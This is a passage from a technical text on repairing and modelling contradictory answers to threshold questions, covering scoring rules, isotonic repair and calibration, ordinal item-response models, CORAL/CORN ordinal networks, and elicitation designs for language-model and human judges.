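*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) uses the same geometry to prove a theorem about forecasts. A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the stated probability and whether the event happened. The rule is proper if forecasters can minimise their expected penalty only by stating what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60% and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%.

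Predd and colleagues proved that for any set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them has a lower total penalty however events turn out. No such set exists for forecasts that already obey the laws. Their theorem covers every proper scoring rule that varies continuously with the stated probability. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) describes a later extension to rules that don't just add up separate penalties for each forecast, and finds the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

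In one of their examples, an event E can happen only if F does, but the forecaster gives 95% to E and 55% to F. On a ladder, F would be the lower rung and E the higher one. Isotonic repair gives 75% to both, and the squared penalties are these:

| What happens | 95% and 55% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Both E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Only F | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The repaired forecasts win in every row, by at least 0.08, which is again the squared distance they moved.

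Their proof uses a different measure of distance for each scoring rule, so the nearest consistent forecasts can differ slightly between rules. With the logarithmic rule, the nearest forecasts for two clashing rungs come from averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities. The guaranteed improvement in score equals the betting profit that Paleka and colleagues proposed as a measure of a violation.

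### When a repaired forecast gets worse

The guarantee covers only the total, not any single answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote at 0.40, and by at least 5% at 0.50. This is a violation on a two-rung ladder, and isotonic repair changes both forecasts to 0.45.

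If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts have improved. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and is now off by 0.05, while the second was off by 0.20 and is now off by 0.15. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. Here are the totals for these cases and one more, with sorting for comparison:

| Forecasts | Truth 0.50 and 0.40 | Truth 0.40 and 0.30 | Truth 0.45 and 0.45 |
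|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
| Isotonic: 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Sorted: 0.50 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.005 |

Sorting never increases the total squared error either. For two answers in the wrong order, it leaves a smaller error than isotonic repair when the true probabilities differ by more than half the gap between the answers, here 0.05. A questioner who expects the response curve to fall steeply between two rungs therefore has some reason to prefer sorting. But when the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, sorting moves the correct forecast from 0.40 to 0.50, further than isotonic repair does.

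Yuan and colleagues say that whether the repair is an improvement depends entirely on the unknown truth. This is correct for each forecast separately, but too pessimistic about the combined squared error of the two. It is more nearly right for absolute error. When the truth is 0.40 and 0.30, the absolute errors total 0.20 both before and after the repair, which only moves error from the second forecast to the first. The guarantee on combined squared error does not protect someone who will act on the first forecast alone.

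Knowing which answer is more reliable would help. If we give the first forecast four times the weight of the second, both become 0.42 instead of 0.45, and the first is off by only 0.02. We can't infer the weights from the contradiction, since it would look the same if the second forecast were the more reliable one. Yuan and colleagues found that projecting a language model's real forecasts onto the consistent set lowered their average squared error by 2.79%.

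### A consistent judge with a bias

Suppose a judge overrates every plan by 0.2. It rates a plan worth 0.45 at 0.65, so it answers yes at thresholds up to 0.6 and no from 0.7. These answers are already consistent, so the repair changes nothing. The count reading is 0.65 and the error is still 0.2. More rungs or repeats would not help, because an accurate judge would give the same answers for a plan worth 0.65.

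Removing the bias requires information from outside the ladder. Isotonic calibration uses reference scores, such as experts' ratings of the same plans. It sorts many plans by the judge's reading and fits the reference scores with a curve that never falls as the reading rises. If plans that the judge places at 0.65 have an average reference score of 0.45, the curve maps 0.65 to 0.45. The pooling procedure is the same as before, except that the direction is reversed and it runs across many plans instead of across the rungs for one plan.

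*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses isotonic calibration because some language models consistently score texts higher or lower than human annotators. It fits a separate map for each judge within each dataset, so the correction can differ between kinds of text.

A clinical study shows the effect of calibrating a jury of such judges. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, compared ten language models with the routine diagnoses at a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Panels of two specialists worked out reference diagnoses for 300 patients. Scoring every model on every patient would have taken the panels too long, so a jury of three language models did the scoring, on a scale from 1 to 5. The panels also scored 330 of the diagnoses, and the jury was about one point stricter on average.

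Bassett and colleagues fitted isotonic maps from the jury's scores to the panels' scores, one for each juror on each of four criteria, including diagnostic accuracy and patient safety. This removed the average difference of one point. But an isotonic fit always makes the average difference zero on the data used to fit it, so this is not evidence about new cases. They tested the maps by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain.

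Calibration also narrowed the differences between the diagnosticians. The average for GPT-5.1, the best model, rose from 3.35 to 4.01, while the average for the hospital's own diagnoses rose from 2.50 to 3.57. The gap between them shrank from 0.85 to 0.44, and the relative spread between best and worst fell from 29% to 13%. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the scale's upper limit, since the maps raise every score but no score can exceed 5.

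Imperfect agreement between the jury and the panels probably contributes as well. The map gives the average panel score for each jury score, and averages vary less than the scores that go into them. Their rank correlation was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the criterion, so this effect could be substantial.

Anyone who applies a threshold to the calibrated scores has to allow for their narrower spread. Before calibration, between 10% and 23% of cases fell below the study's cutoff for severe risk, depending on who made the diagnosis. Afterwards, with the cutoff raised from 2 to 2.5, the figure was under 3% whoever made it. This was partly because the scores had risen by about a point and the cutoff by only half a point. But a map that predicts averages will also produce few very low scores, even if the panels would have given some.

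The result can only be as good as the reference. When other specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses, their scores for diagnostic accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.68 for the jury. Bassett and colleagues also asked their most senior specialists to settle the 20 cases in which the models and the panels disagreed most. Nine of the ten models did better than the original panels when judged by the senior specialists' diagnoses. These cases were far from typical, but they suggest that the panels gave some correct diagnoses low scores, and a map fitted to such scores would repeat the mistake.

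Even a perfect reference leaves errors that the map can't reach. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, divide the average squared error of a calibrated score into three parts:

N + I + E[(τ(P) − q(P))²].

P is the judge's score, τ is the map, and q(P) is the average true result among cases with that score. N is unpredictable noise, and I is the predictable variation in results among cases with the same score. The map affects only the last term of the formula.

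In their example, a model is 90% confident in every answer but right only 80% of the time, and all of its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 80% reduces the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16. Taking into account which questions involve converting units would remove the remaining 0.16, but a map whose only input is the confidence can't do that. Similarly, if a judge overrates well-written plans by 0.2 and judges the others correctly, calibration applies a correction between 0 and 0.2, which is wrong for both kinds.

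Forcing the map to preserve the judge's order can add a further loss, which Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. Suppose plans with a reading of 0.6 have an average reference value of 0.5, and an equal number of plans with a reading of 0.7 have an average of 0.4. Isotonic calibration gives them all 0.45. Pooling can erase a real difference here, because the plans a judge rates higher may not be better. On a ladder, pooling can only reduce the total error, because the correct answers never rise.

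## Ordinal models: estimating one value behind all the answers

Unlike isotonic repair, which edits the judge's answers until no contradictions remain, an ordinal model leaves the answers unchanged. It assumes that a single latent value determines the probability of every possible answer on the ladder. The estimate is the value that makes the judge's actual answers most likely.

### Models for a single graded answer

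Statisticians developed the best-known ordinal models for data with one grade per case, such as a customer's rating from one to five stars. The standard one is the cumulative-link model, which Peter McCullagh set out in 1980. Agresti (1999) writes it as

logit P(Y ≤ j) = αⱼ − β·x.

Here Y is the grade, j is any grade except the highest, and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The αⱼ are cut-points between grades, x stands for known features of the case, and β for their weights. A feature shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every cut-point. Agresti notes that the model is convenient because nobody has to assign numbers to the grades and merging grades leaves β the same.

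The psychologist Fumiko Samejima published a close relative in 1969, the graded response model, for tests of ability. It has an unobserved value θ in place of the known features:

P(Y ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

The cut-point b_k is the value at which a grade of k or higher has a 50% chance, and the slope a sets how sharply the probability rises around it. The probability of a single grade is the probability of that grade or higher minus the probability of the next grade or higher. If a plan has a 70% chance of a grade above 0.6 and a 30% chance of a grade above 0.7, it has a 40% chance of the grade in between.

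Applying these models to a ladder of separate questions is a common mistake. The formula for P(Y ≥ k) looks just like the probability of a yes on rung k, but both models describe one answer per case. A judge who grades a plan "between 0.6 and 0.7" has implicitly said yes up to 0.6 and no from 0.7. No grade implies a no at 0.6 and a yes at 0.7, so a contradictory ladder has probability zero under either model, whatever the latent value. In the noise model's terms, the judge compares one impression with all the cut-points, so all the error is shared.

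An analyst who tries to fit such a model to nine separate answers cannot proceed once a ladder contains a violation. Discarding the contradictory ladders would overstate the judge's consistency. Using the number of yeses as the grade avoids the problem, but it makes a contradictory ladder indistinguishable from a consistent one with the same count.

### A model for separate answers

Rungs that the judge answers separately need a model in which each answer has its own error:

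logit P(yes on rung k for plan i) = a(θᵢ − b_k).

The probability of a whole ladder is the product of the probabilities of its nine answers. This assumes that once we know the latent value, knowing one answer doesn't help us predict another. Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, calls this local independence. We can calculate the probability of a contradiction the same way. If the chance of yes is 70% at 0.6 and 30% at 0.7, the chance of answering no at 0.6 and yes at 0.7 is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

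SAS's software manual *The IRT Procedure* notes that the graded response model reduces to this form when a question has only two answers. Software for graded responses can therefore fit the model if the analyst enters the ladder as nine questions with two answers each rather than as one question with ten grades.

To fit the earlier nine-rung ladder, with its no at 0.6 and yes at 0.7, suppose that the cut-points are exactly 0.1 to 0.9 and the judge's error is 0.1. The earlier noise model used a normal curve. Samejima, in a later article, gives 1.702 as the usual factor for making the logistic curve imitate it, so the slope is about 1.7/0.1 = 17. Multiplying the nine probabilities gives these results:

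| Latent value | Probability of exactly these nine answers |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.2% |
| 0.65 | 7.5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% |

The maximum is at 0.650, whereas flipping as few answers as possible led to a tie between 0.55 and 0.75. Although 0.65 requires two mistakes, it fits the model better because both are near misses with a probability of 30% each. At 0.55, the single mistake would be a yes to "above 0.7", which has a probability of only 7%.

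The estimate agrees with the count reading because, in the logistic model, all the information about θ is in the sum of the yeses, each weighted by the slope of its rung. Samejima credits this result to Birnbaum. If the slopes are equal, only the number of yeses matters. On an evenly spaced ladder, the estimate is then almost the same as the count reading, except near the ends of the scale. A ladder with nine yeses has no finite estimate, since a higher latent value always makes nine yeses more likely. If we confine the value to the scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is 1, compared with a count reading of 0.95.

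This justification for the count reading of a contradictory ladder depends on the shape of the error. Ladder B from the earlier comparisons has a stray no at 0.1 and then six yeses. With the logistic curve, its estimate is 0.65, like that of any ladder with six yeses. With the normal curve, it is 0.52, because large errors are so improbable under that curve that the best fit moves closer to the no at 0.1, even though it then fits several good answers less well. If we instead assume that the judge has a 1% chance of giving a stray answer on any rung, for example by misreading the question, the no at 0.1 hardly affects the fit and the estimate is 0.75. When a stray answer is far from the switch point, the estimate is determined by what the analyst assumes about rare mistakes.

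### Error size and standard error

Isotonic repair returns a set of answers without any indication of how far to trust them. The ordinal model gives a standard error, which for equal slopes is

1/(a√Σp(1 − p)),

where p is the fitted probability of a yes and the sum runs over the rungs. On the nine-rung ladder it comes to about 0.08. The quantity p(1 − p) is largest when the judge could go either way, so the four rungs from 0.5 to 0.8 supply about 95% of the sum. The judge's answers at 0.1 and 0.2 tell us almost nothing about a plan near 0.65, unless they are wrong.

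We assumed an error of 0.1, but the model can also estimate the error. The best fit to this ladder alone has an error of about 0.13. One ladder is a poor basis for the estimate, because a ladder without violations always fits best with an infinite slope, meaning no error, and we have seen that a noisy judge produces many such ladders. The analyst therefore fits one slope to the same judge's ladders for many plans.

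Local independence matters most for the standard error. Suppose the judge's total error is 0.1 on each answer, but half its variance is shared across the ladder. The model includes the shared half in the plan's latent value, so a fit to many ladders would count only the independent half as error and give a standard error of about 0.06. The estimates would actually scatter around the judge's usual value for the plan by about 0.095.

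### Cut-points in the wrong order

With many ladders, we can estimate the cut-points from the data instead of assuming that the judge reads "above 0.6" as a threshold of 0.6. A rung that the judge affirms for fewer plans gets a higher cut-point.

For any two rungs, only the plans with different answers matter. Let n₁ be the number of plans with a yes at 0.6 and a no at 0.7, and n₂ the number with the contradictory pair. In the logistic model with equal slopes, the expected ratio of the two is

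n₁/n₂ = exp(a(b₀.₇ − b₀.₆)).

The latent values cancel, so the ratio is the same for a batch of good plans and a batch of bad ones. With a slope of 17 and cut-points at 0.6 and 0.7, the ratio is e^1.7, or about 5.5. A judge with an error of 0.1 should give one contradictory pair for every five or six pairs in the right order.

Suppose 80 plans get different answers on these rungs, 30 in the right order and 50 in the wrong one. The estimated gap between the cut-points is then ln(30/50)/17 = −0.03, so "above 0.7" has the lower cut-point. Random error doesn't explain this. It can bring the ratio of right to wrong orders down toward 1, but only luck can take it below 1. A judge who flipped coins would produce 50 or more wrong orders out of 80 less than 2% of the time. The judge probably treats one of the rungs differently, like the language models that accepted €9 and turned down €10.

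Forcing the cut-points into the right order before looking at them would be a mistake. The graded response model has that constraint built in, which is reasonable for grades on a single scale but would hide the reversal on a ladder of separate questions.

### When the slopes differ

So far, every rung has had the same slope. A judge may be steadier on some thresholds than on others, for instance because 0.5 has a familiar meaning and 0.6 does not, so we could give each rung its own slope. But two S-shaped curves with different slopes always cross somewhere.

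Suppose the lower rung has a slope of 5 and a cut-point of 0.6, and the higher rung has a slope of 10 and a cut-point of 0.7. Their probabilities are equal when 5(θ − 0.6) = 10(θ − 0.7), which gives θ = 0.8.

| Latent value | Yes to "above 0.6" | Yes to "above 0.7" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 56% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 88% |

For a plan with a value above 0.8, the model predicts that the judge will say yes to the higher threshold more often than to the lower one. At 0.9, the predicted chance of the contradictory pair, a no at 0.6 and a yes at 0.7, is 16%, while the chance of a yes at 0.6 and a no at 0.7 is only 10%. The same curves would be impossible in a model for a single grade, because the chance of a grade between 0.6 and 0.7 would be the 82% chance of exceeding 0.6 minus the 88% chance of exceeding 0.7, or −6%. In the graded response model, slopes can therefore differ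 between questions but not between the cut-points within a question.

To test whether the slopes are equal, the analyst can compare the ratio n₁/n₂ in the better and worse halves of the plans. The ratio should be about the same in both if the slopes are equal, but with the slopes in the example it would fall as the plans get better. To test all nine rungs at once, the analyst can fit the model once with a shared slope and once with a separate slope for each rung. If the slopes are equal, the eight extra parameters should raise twice the log-likelihood by more than 15.5 only about 5% of the time.

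With thousands of ladders, even a trivial difference in slope will fail such a test, so it also matters where the curves cross. If they cross at 1.4 on a scale that ends at 1, the model with equal slopes is good enough. *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* (Christensen) describes software that lets some effects differ between cut-points while others stay the same, or lets the size of the error vary from case to case. Letting the error vary would suit a judge who is noisier on long plans than on short ones.

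### Value and bias on one ladder

Adding 0.2 to the latent value and to every cut-point leaves all the differences θ − b_k unchanged, and therefore all the answer probabilities too. The model is therefore no better than isotonic repair at detecting a judge who overrates every plan by 0.2. The estimate of 0.65 for the nine-rung ladder depends on the assumption that the judge reads the thresholds as the questioner meant them.

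Adding more plans doesn't help if the same judge answers for all of them, because the shift can apply to every plan. Samejima made the more general point, about ability, that the origin and unit of a latent scale are arbitrary, and that without an outside criterion we can't tell whether A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C. When analysts estimate the cut-points, they usually fix the scale by giving the latent values a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an average plan has the value 0 whether the batch is excellent or dreadful.

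A second judge makes it possible to estimate a difference in severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which has separate terms for influences such as the severity of the rater. In the notation used here, and with the slope set to 1 by choice of unit,

logit P(yes) = θᵢ − c_j − b_k,

where c_j is the severity of judge j. If one judge's switch points are on average 0.2 higher than another's on the same plans, the model puts that down to severity. It can't tell which of the two is right, and if both overrate every plan by 0.2, the error disappears into the latent values. Removing it takes reference scores, as in isotonic calibration.

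### Ordinal models of language-model judges

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) fits the graded response model to ratings from seven language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models judged summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and generated images. Each judge saw every instruction in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The fitted model has one latent quality for each text or image, shared across the four versions, but a separate slope and set of cut-points for each version.

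The fit gives two measures. The first, C_V, measures how much the spread of latent quality within a grade varies between the four versions, and Choi and colleagues accept values up to 0.1. The second, the marginal reliability ρ, is the share of variance in the latent values that is not estimation error, and they want at least 0.7. GPT-4o met both standards on three of the four criteria for summaries, but no judge met both on every criterion.

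Two of the dialogue criteria had only yes-or-no answers, so they were the closest in the study to single threshold questions. For "understandable", ρ was between 0.34 and 0.53, the lowest range for any criterion, and for "grounded" it was between 0.70 and 0.73. The other three dialogue criteria had three grades, and when the researchers changed the scale to five grades, ρ rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 for all seven judges. Seven grades brought no consistent further gain. A five-grade scale has four cut-points, which suggests that asking about several thresholds is better than asking about one, with little benefit from going beyond four. But these judges chose one grade from a list, and nine separate questions may behave differently.

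More detailed instructions generally made the judges less sensitive to the wording. Choi and colleagues report a further improvement from step-by-step reasoning, but their figures don't show this for every model. For GPT-4o-mini, C_V got worse on all five dialogue criteria when they added reasoning to the detailed instructions, for example from 0.21 to 0.47 on naturalness.

A high ρ is weaker evidence than it looks because the four versions of an instruction are almost identical and the judges ran at temperature 0. If a judge misunderstands a text in the same way all four times, the model counts the misunderstanding as quality. The results for images suggest that this matters. They had the highest reliabilities in the study, from 0.80 to 0.96, but the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings of the same images, compared with correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 for text. Choi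 and colleagues think the models may be measuring something other than what people mean by image quality.

In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026), the latent value θ is instead a language model's ability to grade students' answers, and b is the difficulty of grading a particular answer. Such a model can rank graders, but only if the correct grades are known. Published fits of the separate-answer model to a language model's ladder of quality questions are hard to find. The nearest equivalents are S-shaped curves fitted to choices between gambles and sure amounts, or to payments for waiting. These curves are the same logistic model with one ladder, many repeats and a slope estimated from the data.

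### Predictors that answer threshold questions

Machine-learning programs trained on examples to answer threshold questions can also give contradictory answers. The right answers are available for training and testing these programs, so we can check whether removing contradictions improves accuracy.

Frank and Hall (2001), in *A Simple Approach to Ordinal Classification*, trained a separate decision tree for each threshold. To predict whether a day is cool, mild or hot, one tree estimates the probability of "warmer than cool" and the other of "warmer than mild". The probability of a mild day is then

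P(warmer than cool) × (1 − P(warmer than mild)).

For consistent probabilities of 80% and 50%, this gives 40% instead of the correct difference of 30%, so the probabilities of the three classes add up to 110%. The product would be right if the two answers had independent errors, as in the separate-answer model. It also has the practical advantage of never being negative. If the trees contradict each other with 50% and 80%, the difference is −30%, while the product is 10%.

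Frank and Hall's method doesn't force the trees to agree, but it worked well. They took 29 datasets with numerical targets and divided each target into ranges. With five ranges, the method was significantly more accurate than an ordinary decision tree on 17 datasets and significantly less accurate on one. With ten ranges, it was significantly more accurate on 22 and significantly less accurate on two.

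Niu, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Ordinal Regression with Multiple Output CNN for Age Estimation*, replaced the separate classifiers with one neural network whose outputs, one for each age threshold, share all the earlier layers. On two collections of photographs, its average error was 3.27 and 3.34 years, compared with 3.82 and 3.84 for the best earlier method they tested. The researchers knew that the outputs could contradict each other but allowed it because they thought preventing it would make training much more complicated.

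The shared weights that Cao and colleagues introduced prevent contradictory answers without that drawback. Their method, CORAL, computes a single score g for each face, and the probability of "older than threshold k" depends on g + b_k, where only the bias b_k differs between thresholds. This is the ordinal model with equal slopes, and g is the latent value. The curves are copies of each other, shifted sideways, so they can't cross. Cao and colleagues also prove that minimizing the training error puts the biases in the right order. Suppose the bias for "older than 21" were larger than the bias for "older than 20". We could lower the first to match the second, or raise the second to match the first. For people who are over 21, or not over 20, the effects of these two changes on the error add up to zero. For people who are exactly 21, both changes reduce the error. At least one of the changes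 must therefore reduce the total error, so the original biases weren't optimal.

The proof assumes that the training data has no contradictions, which is true of ages, since nobody is over 21 but not over 20. If we trained the same network on a judge's contradictory ladders, the contradictory examples would form a fourth group, and both changes would increase the loss on that group. With enough such examples, the best biases could be in the wrong order, like the cut-points in the example with 50 reversals.

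CORAL had a lower average error than Niu and colleagues' method on all three photo collections: 2.64 years against 2.83, 3.47 against 3.51, and 5.25 against 5.38. The difference on the second collection is no larger than the variation between training runs. The unconstrained network produced between 0.8 and 2.3 inconsistencies per face on average, with more on faces whose age it got wrong. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency harms accuracy, but a blurred photograph could easily cause both the inconsistencies and the wrong age.

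Sharing one score between all thresholds also limits what a network can learn. Wrinkles might help to separate 50 from 60 but not 16 from 17. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (Shi, Cao and Raschka, 2021) removes this limit with a method called CORN. Each output estimates the chance that someone is over one threshold given that they are over the previous one. The output for 21, for example, is trained only on people over 20. Multiplying the outputs up to a threshold gives the probability of being over it, and because no output can exceed 1, this probability can never rise from one threshold to the next. If the first three outputs are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probabilities for the first three thresholds are 0.9, 0.72 and 0.36.

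Shi and colleagues compared the methods on two collections of faces and on Fireman, a table of numerical data with 16 ordered categories. These are the average errors over five training runs, in years for the faces and in categories for Fireman:

| Method | Can it contradict itself? | MORPH-2 faces | AFAD faces | Fireman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues' method | yes | 3.13 | 2.85 | 0.76 |
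| CORAL | no | 2.99 | 2.99 | 0.82 |
| CORN | no | 2.98 | 2.81 | 0.76 |

The unconstrained method, which permits contradictions, beats CORAL on two of the three datasets and ties with CORN on one. (Shi and colleagues write that CORAL also does worse than the unconstrained method on MORPH-2, but by their own figures it does better.) Enforcing consistency evidently does not hurt performance if the method is flexible enough, but it improves performance only slightly.

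Another of their experiments shows more clearly that consistent answers need not be accurate. They trained CORN's outputs on all the examples instead of the conditional subsets and still multiplied them. The results could not contradict each other, but they no longer estimated the probability of passing each threshold. If the outputs correctly learned 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as ordinary probabilities, multiplying them would turn the third into 0.50. The error rose from 2.81 to 3.06 years on AFAD and from 0.43 to 0.68 points on a set of photographs with beauty scores from 1 to 5. On MORPH-2 it fell slightly, from 2.98 to 2.93 years.

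A questioner could adapt CORN's method for a judge who answers with probabilities by asking, "Suppose the plan is above 0.6. How likely is it to be above 0.7?" Multiplying the answers would give a ladder without violations, even from a confused judge, but small errors would build up. If the judge understates each of the nine conditional probabilities by 5% of its value, the result for "above 0.9" is 63% of what it should be.

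## Asking again, asking together and reconciling answers

Isotonic repair and ordinal models work with answers the judge has already given. If the judge is still available, the questioner can also ask every rung again, show all the rungs together, or point out the contradiction and ask the judge to resolve it. Any of these can remove violations, but not all of them bring the answers closer to the truth.

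### Repeating every rung

Suppose the judge answers each rung m times, with fresh independent error each time, and the questioner keeps the majority answer. If a single answer is wrong with probability e and m is odd, the majority is wrong with probability

E = Σ C(m, k) eᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k larger than m/2 and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of m. For three answers this is 3e²(1 − e) + e³. If the value lies between two rungs, a violation on that pair takes a wrong majority on both, so its probability is the product of the two values of E. For the noisy judge with a value of 0.65 and an error of 0.1, the rates fall like this:

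| Answers per rung | Wrong majority at 0.6 (or at 0.7) | Violation on the pair 0.6/0.7 | Violation on the ladder 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 23% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 17% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 9 | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Violations fall faster than mistakes because each violation requires two mistakes. With nine answers per rung, about 21% of the four-rung ladders contain a wrong majority answer, but only 1.2% contain a violation.

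Averaging the answers is better than taking the majority for estimating the judge's value. Suppose that value is 0.62. After many repeats, the majority says yes up to 0.6 and no from 0.7, which gives a count reading of 0.65. The share of yeses is 58% at 0.6 and 21% at 0.7, and adding up the shares on all nine rungs, instead of counting majorities, gives a reading of 0.62. The average can locate the value more finely than the spacing of the rungs because the judge's answers are noisy.

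Repetition does not reduce an error that stays the same each time. If half of the variance in the noisy judge's error comes from a misreading of the plan that persists through all the repeats, nine answers per rung reduce violations on the pair 0.6/0.7 from 3.6% to less than 0.1%, but the typical error of the averaged count reading falls only from 0.095 to 0.074. A shared error that changes between sittings, like a good mood, averages out if the questioner repeats the whole ladder on different days.

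For the language models that scored essays in Sunkavalli's study, the errors that persisted across repeats were about twice as large as those that varied. Averaging ten repeats would therefore reduce the typical error only from about 97 points to 88 on a 1,000-point scale.

When contradictions come from a fixed habit, asking more times can make violations more frequent. Suppose a model accepts €9 for an hour's wait in 60% of calls but €10 in only 40%. If we ask each question once, the model accepts €9 and refuses €10 36% of the time. If we ask each question nine times and take the majority answer, this happens 54% of the time. A violation rate that rises with repetition is therefore a sign of a systematic reversal, which more repeats will not fix.

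### All the rungs at once, or only the switch point

Judges contradict themselves less often when they see the whole ladder at once. In Brown and Healy's experiments, 5% of participants switched back at least once when the questions appeared in a list, compared with 33% when each question appeared on a separate screen.

A drawback of the list was that the answer in one row could depend on whether other rows might count. When participants knew that only the fourteenth row would count, 70% of those with a list chose the risky gamble there. When any row might count, only 52% did. On separate screens the figures were 56% and 59%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Eliciting risk preferences using choice lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) also found that a list changed answers, with online workers choosing a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often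 when the choice was part of a list. Answers in a list can therefore be consistent and still differ from those the same people would give if asked one question at a time.

Some contradictions come from misunderstanding the task, and a questioner can remove those without changing the format. In Bruner (2011), experimenters read out a short script before the written instructions, stressing that only one of the choices would determine the payment. The share of participants who switched back and forth fell from 13.3% to 2.3% in one version of the task and from 25.8% to 6.7% in another, although the format still allowed them to contradict themselves.

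The more drastic option is to ask only for the switch point. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, object that enforcing a single switch may hide people's errors without making them less frequent. Their experiment in Cape Town shows what enforcement can hide. In it, 506 people made ten choices between a prepaid electricity voucher and cash, ranging from a 100-rand voucher against 60 rand in cash to a 60-rand voucher against 100 rand in cash. A tablet showed one choice at a time, and about half of the participants went through them in the opposite order.

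About 24% of participants switched more than once. Jack and colleagues fitted a model with one latent value per person and a separate error on each choice, much like the ordinal model for separate answers. The typical error on a choice was 23 rand, compared with a spread of 42 rand between people's latent values. They could estimate the typical error only because some people contradicted themselves. If the tablet had forced everyone to switch once, these errors would have looked like differences in how much people wanted electricity.

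The order of the choices mattered too. People who started with the choices most favourable to the voucher valued it at 8.9 rand more than cash on average, while those who started at the other end valued it at 2.4 rand less. Jack and colleagues then reanalysed the data as though the questions had stopped at each person's first switch. They used a simpler method that turns each person's answers into a range. This method gave 6.4 and −1.6 rand for the two groups when it used all the answers, and 1.8 and 3.7 rand when it used only the answers up to the first switch.

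The order effect had almost vanished, but only because a second bias offset it. People tended to stay too long with the option that looked best at the start, while stopping at the first switch records the switch too early, as it did for the noisy judge. A researcher who recorded only first switches would have found no sign that order mattered. In a real list of this kind, people who know that switching ends the questions also have a reason to switch early.

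Asking a judge of plans for the switch point amounts to asking for the number directly, which the ladder was meant to avoid. It also makes the reading less accurate, because a single shared error replaces nine partly independent ones. Showing a language model all nine rungs in one prompt would probably have a similar effect.

A single switch point also hides how unsure the judge is. A judge who is certain that a plan is worth between 0.6 and 0.7 can name 0.65, and so can one who thinks it could be worth anything from 0.4 to 0.9. If asked about each rung separately, the second judge would waver over half the scale. A questioner who prefers the list can recover some of this information by presenting the list several times in fresh conversations and checking how far the switch point moves. A judge whose switch point ranges from 0.5 to 0.8 is unsure, even if every list is consistent. But a stable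 switch point doesn't show that the judge is sure, because a model can give the same answer every time for a bad reason.

### Showing the judge the contradiction

A repair formula cannot identify which of two clashing answers was the mistake, but the judge may be able to. A judge who answered "not above 0.6" and "above 0.7" because they misread one of the questions can withdraw the mistaken answer when asked to look at both again.

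The judge can also withdraw both answers. A repair that overrules as few answers as possible would never do this. In the earlier example of the hidden saving and the hidden risk, a judge who considers the two together would reverse both answers.

People seem to benefit from a second look at their answers. Yu and colleagues used a successful nudge that asked participants to review their answers and revise them if they wished. Jack and colleagues describe an experiment by Guiteras and Jack on the pay people would accept for casual work. Contradictions almost disappeared when the experiment repeated each choice four times and explained the expected take-home pay after each. The explanation may have helped as much as the repetition. Jack and colleagues warn that such procedures can introduce bias if people change their answers to please the interviewer. A language model might also change an answer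 only because someone questioned it.

Most of the noisy judge's wrong ladders contain no violation, so reviewing only the contradictory ones would miss them. To make the answers more accurate and not just more consistent, a questioner would have to ask the judge to reconsider some consistent ladders too. This would also show how often the judge changes a correct answer.

### One transcript for every rung

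When each threshold has its own debate, some violations arise because the judge hears different arguments in each one. A questioner can prevent these by replacing the nine debates with a single debate about the plan's value and having the judge answer all nine questions from that transcript.

The judge can still answer each rung in a separate conversation, so random error or a special reaction to a particular threshold can cause violations. Comparing the violation rate in this set-up with the rate for nine separate debates would estimate how much the arguments contribute. But anything the single debate leaves out is missing from every rung. If nobody mentions the hidden risk, the judge overrates the plan across the whole ladder, with no contradiction to reveal the error.

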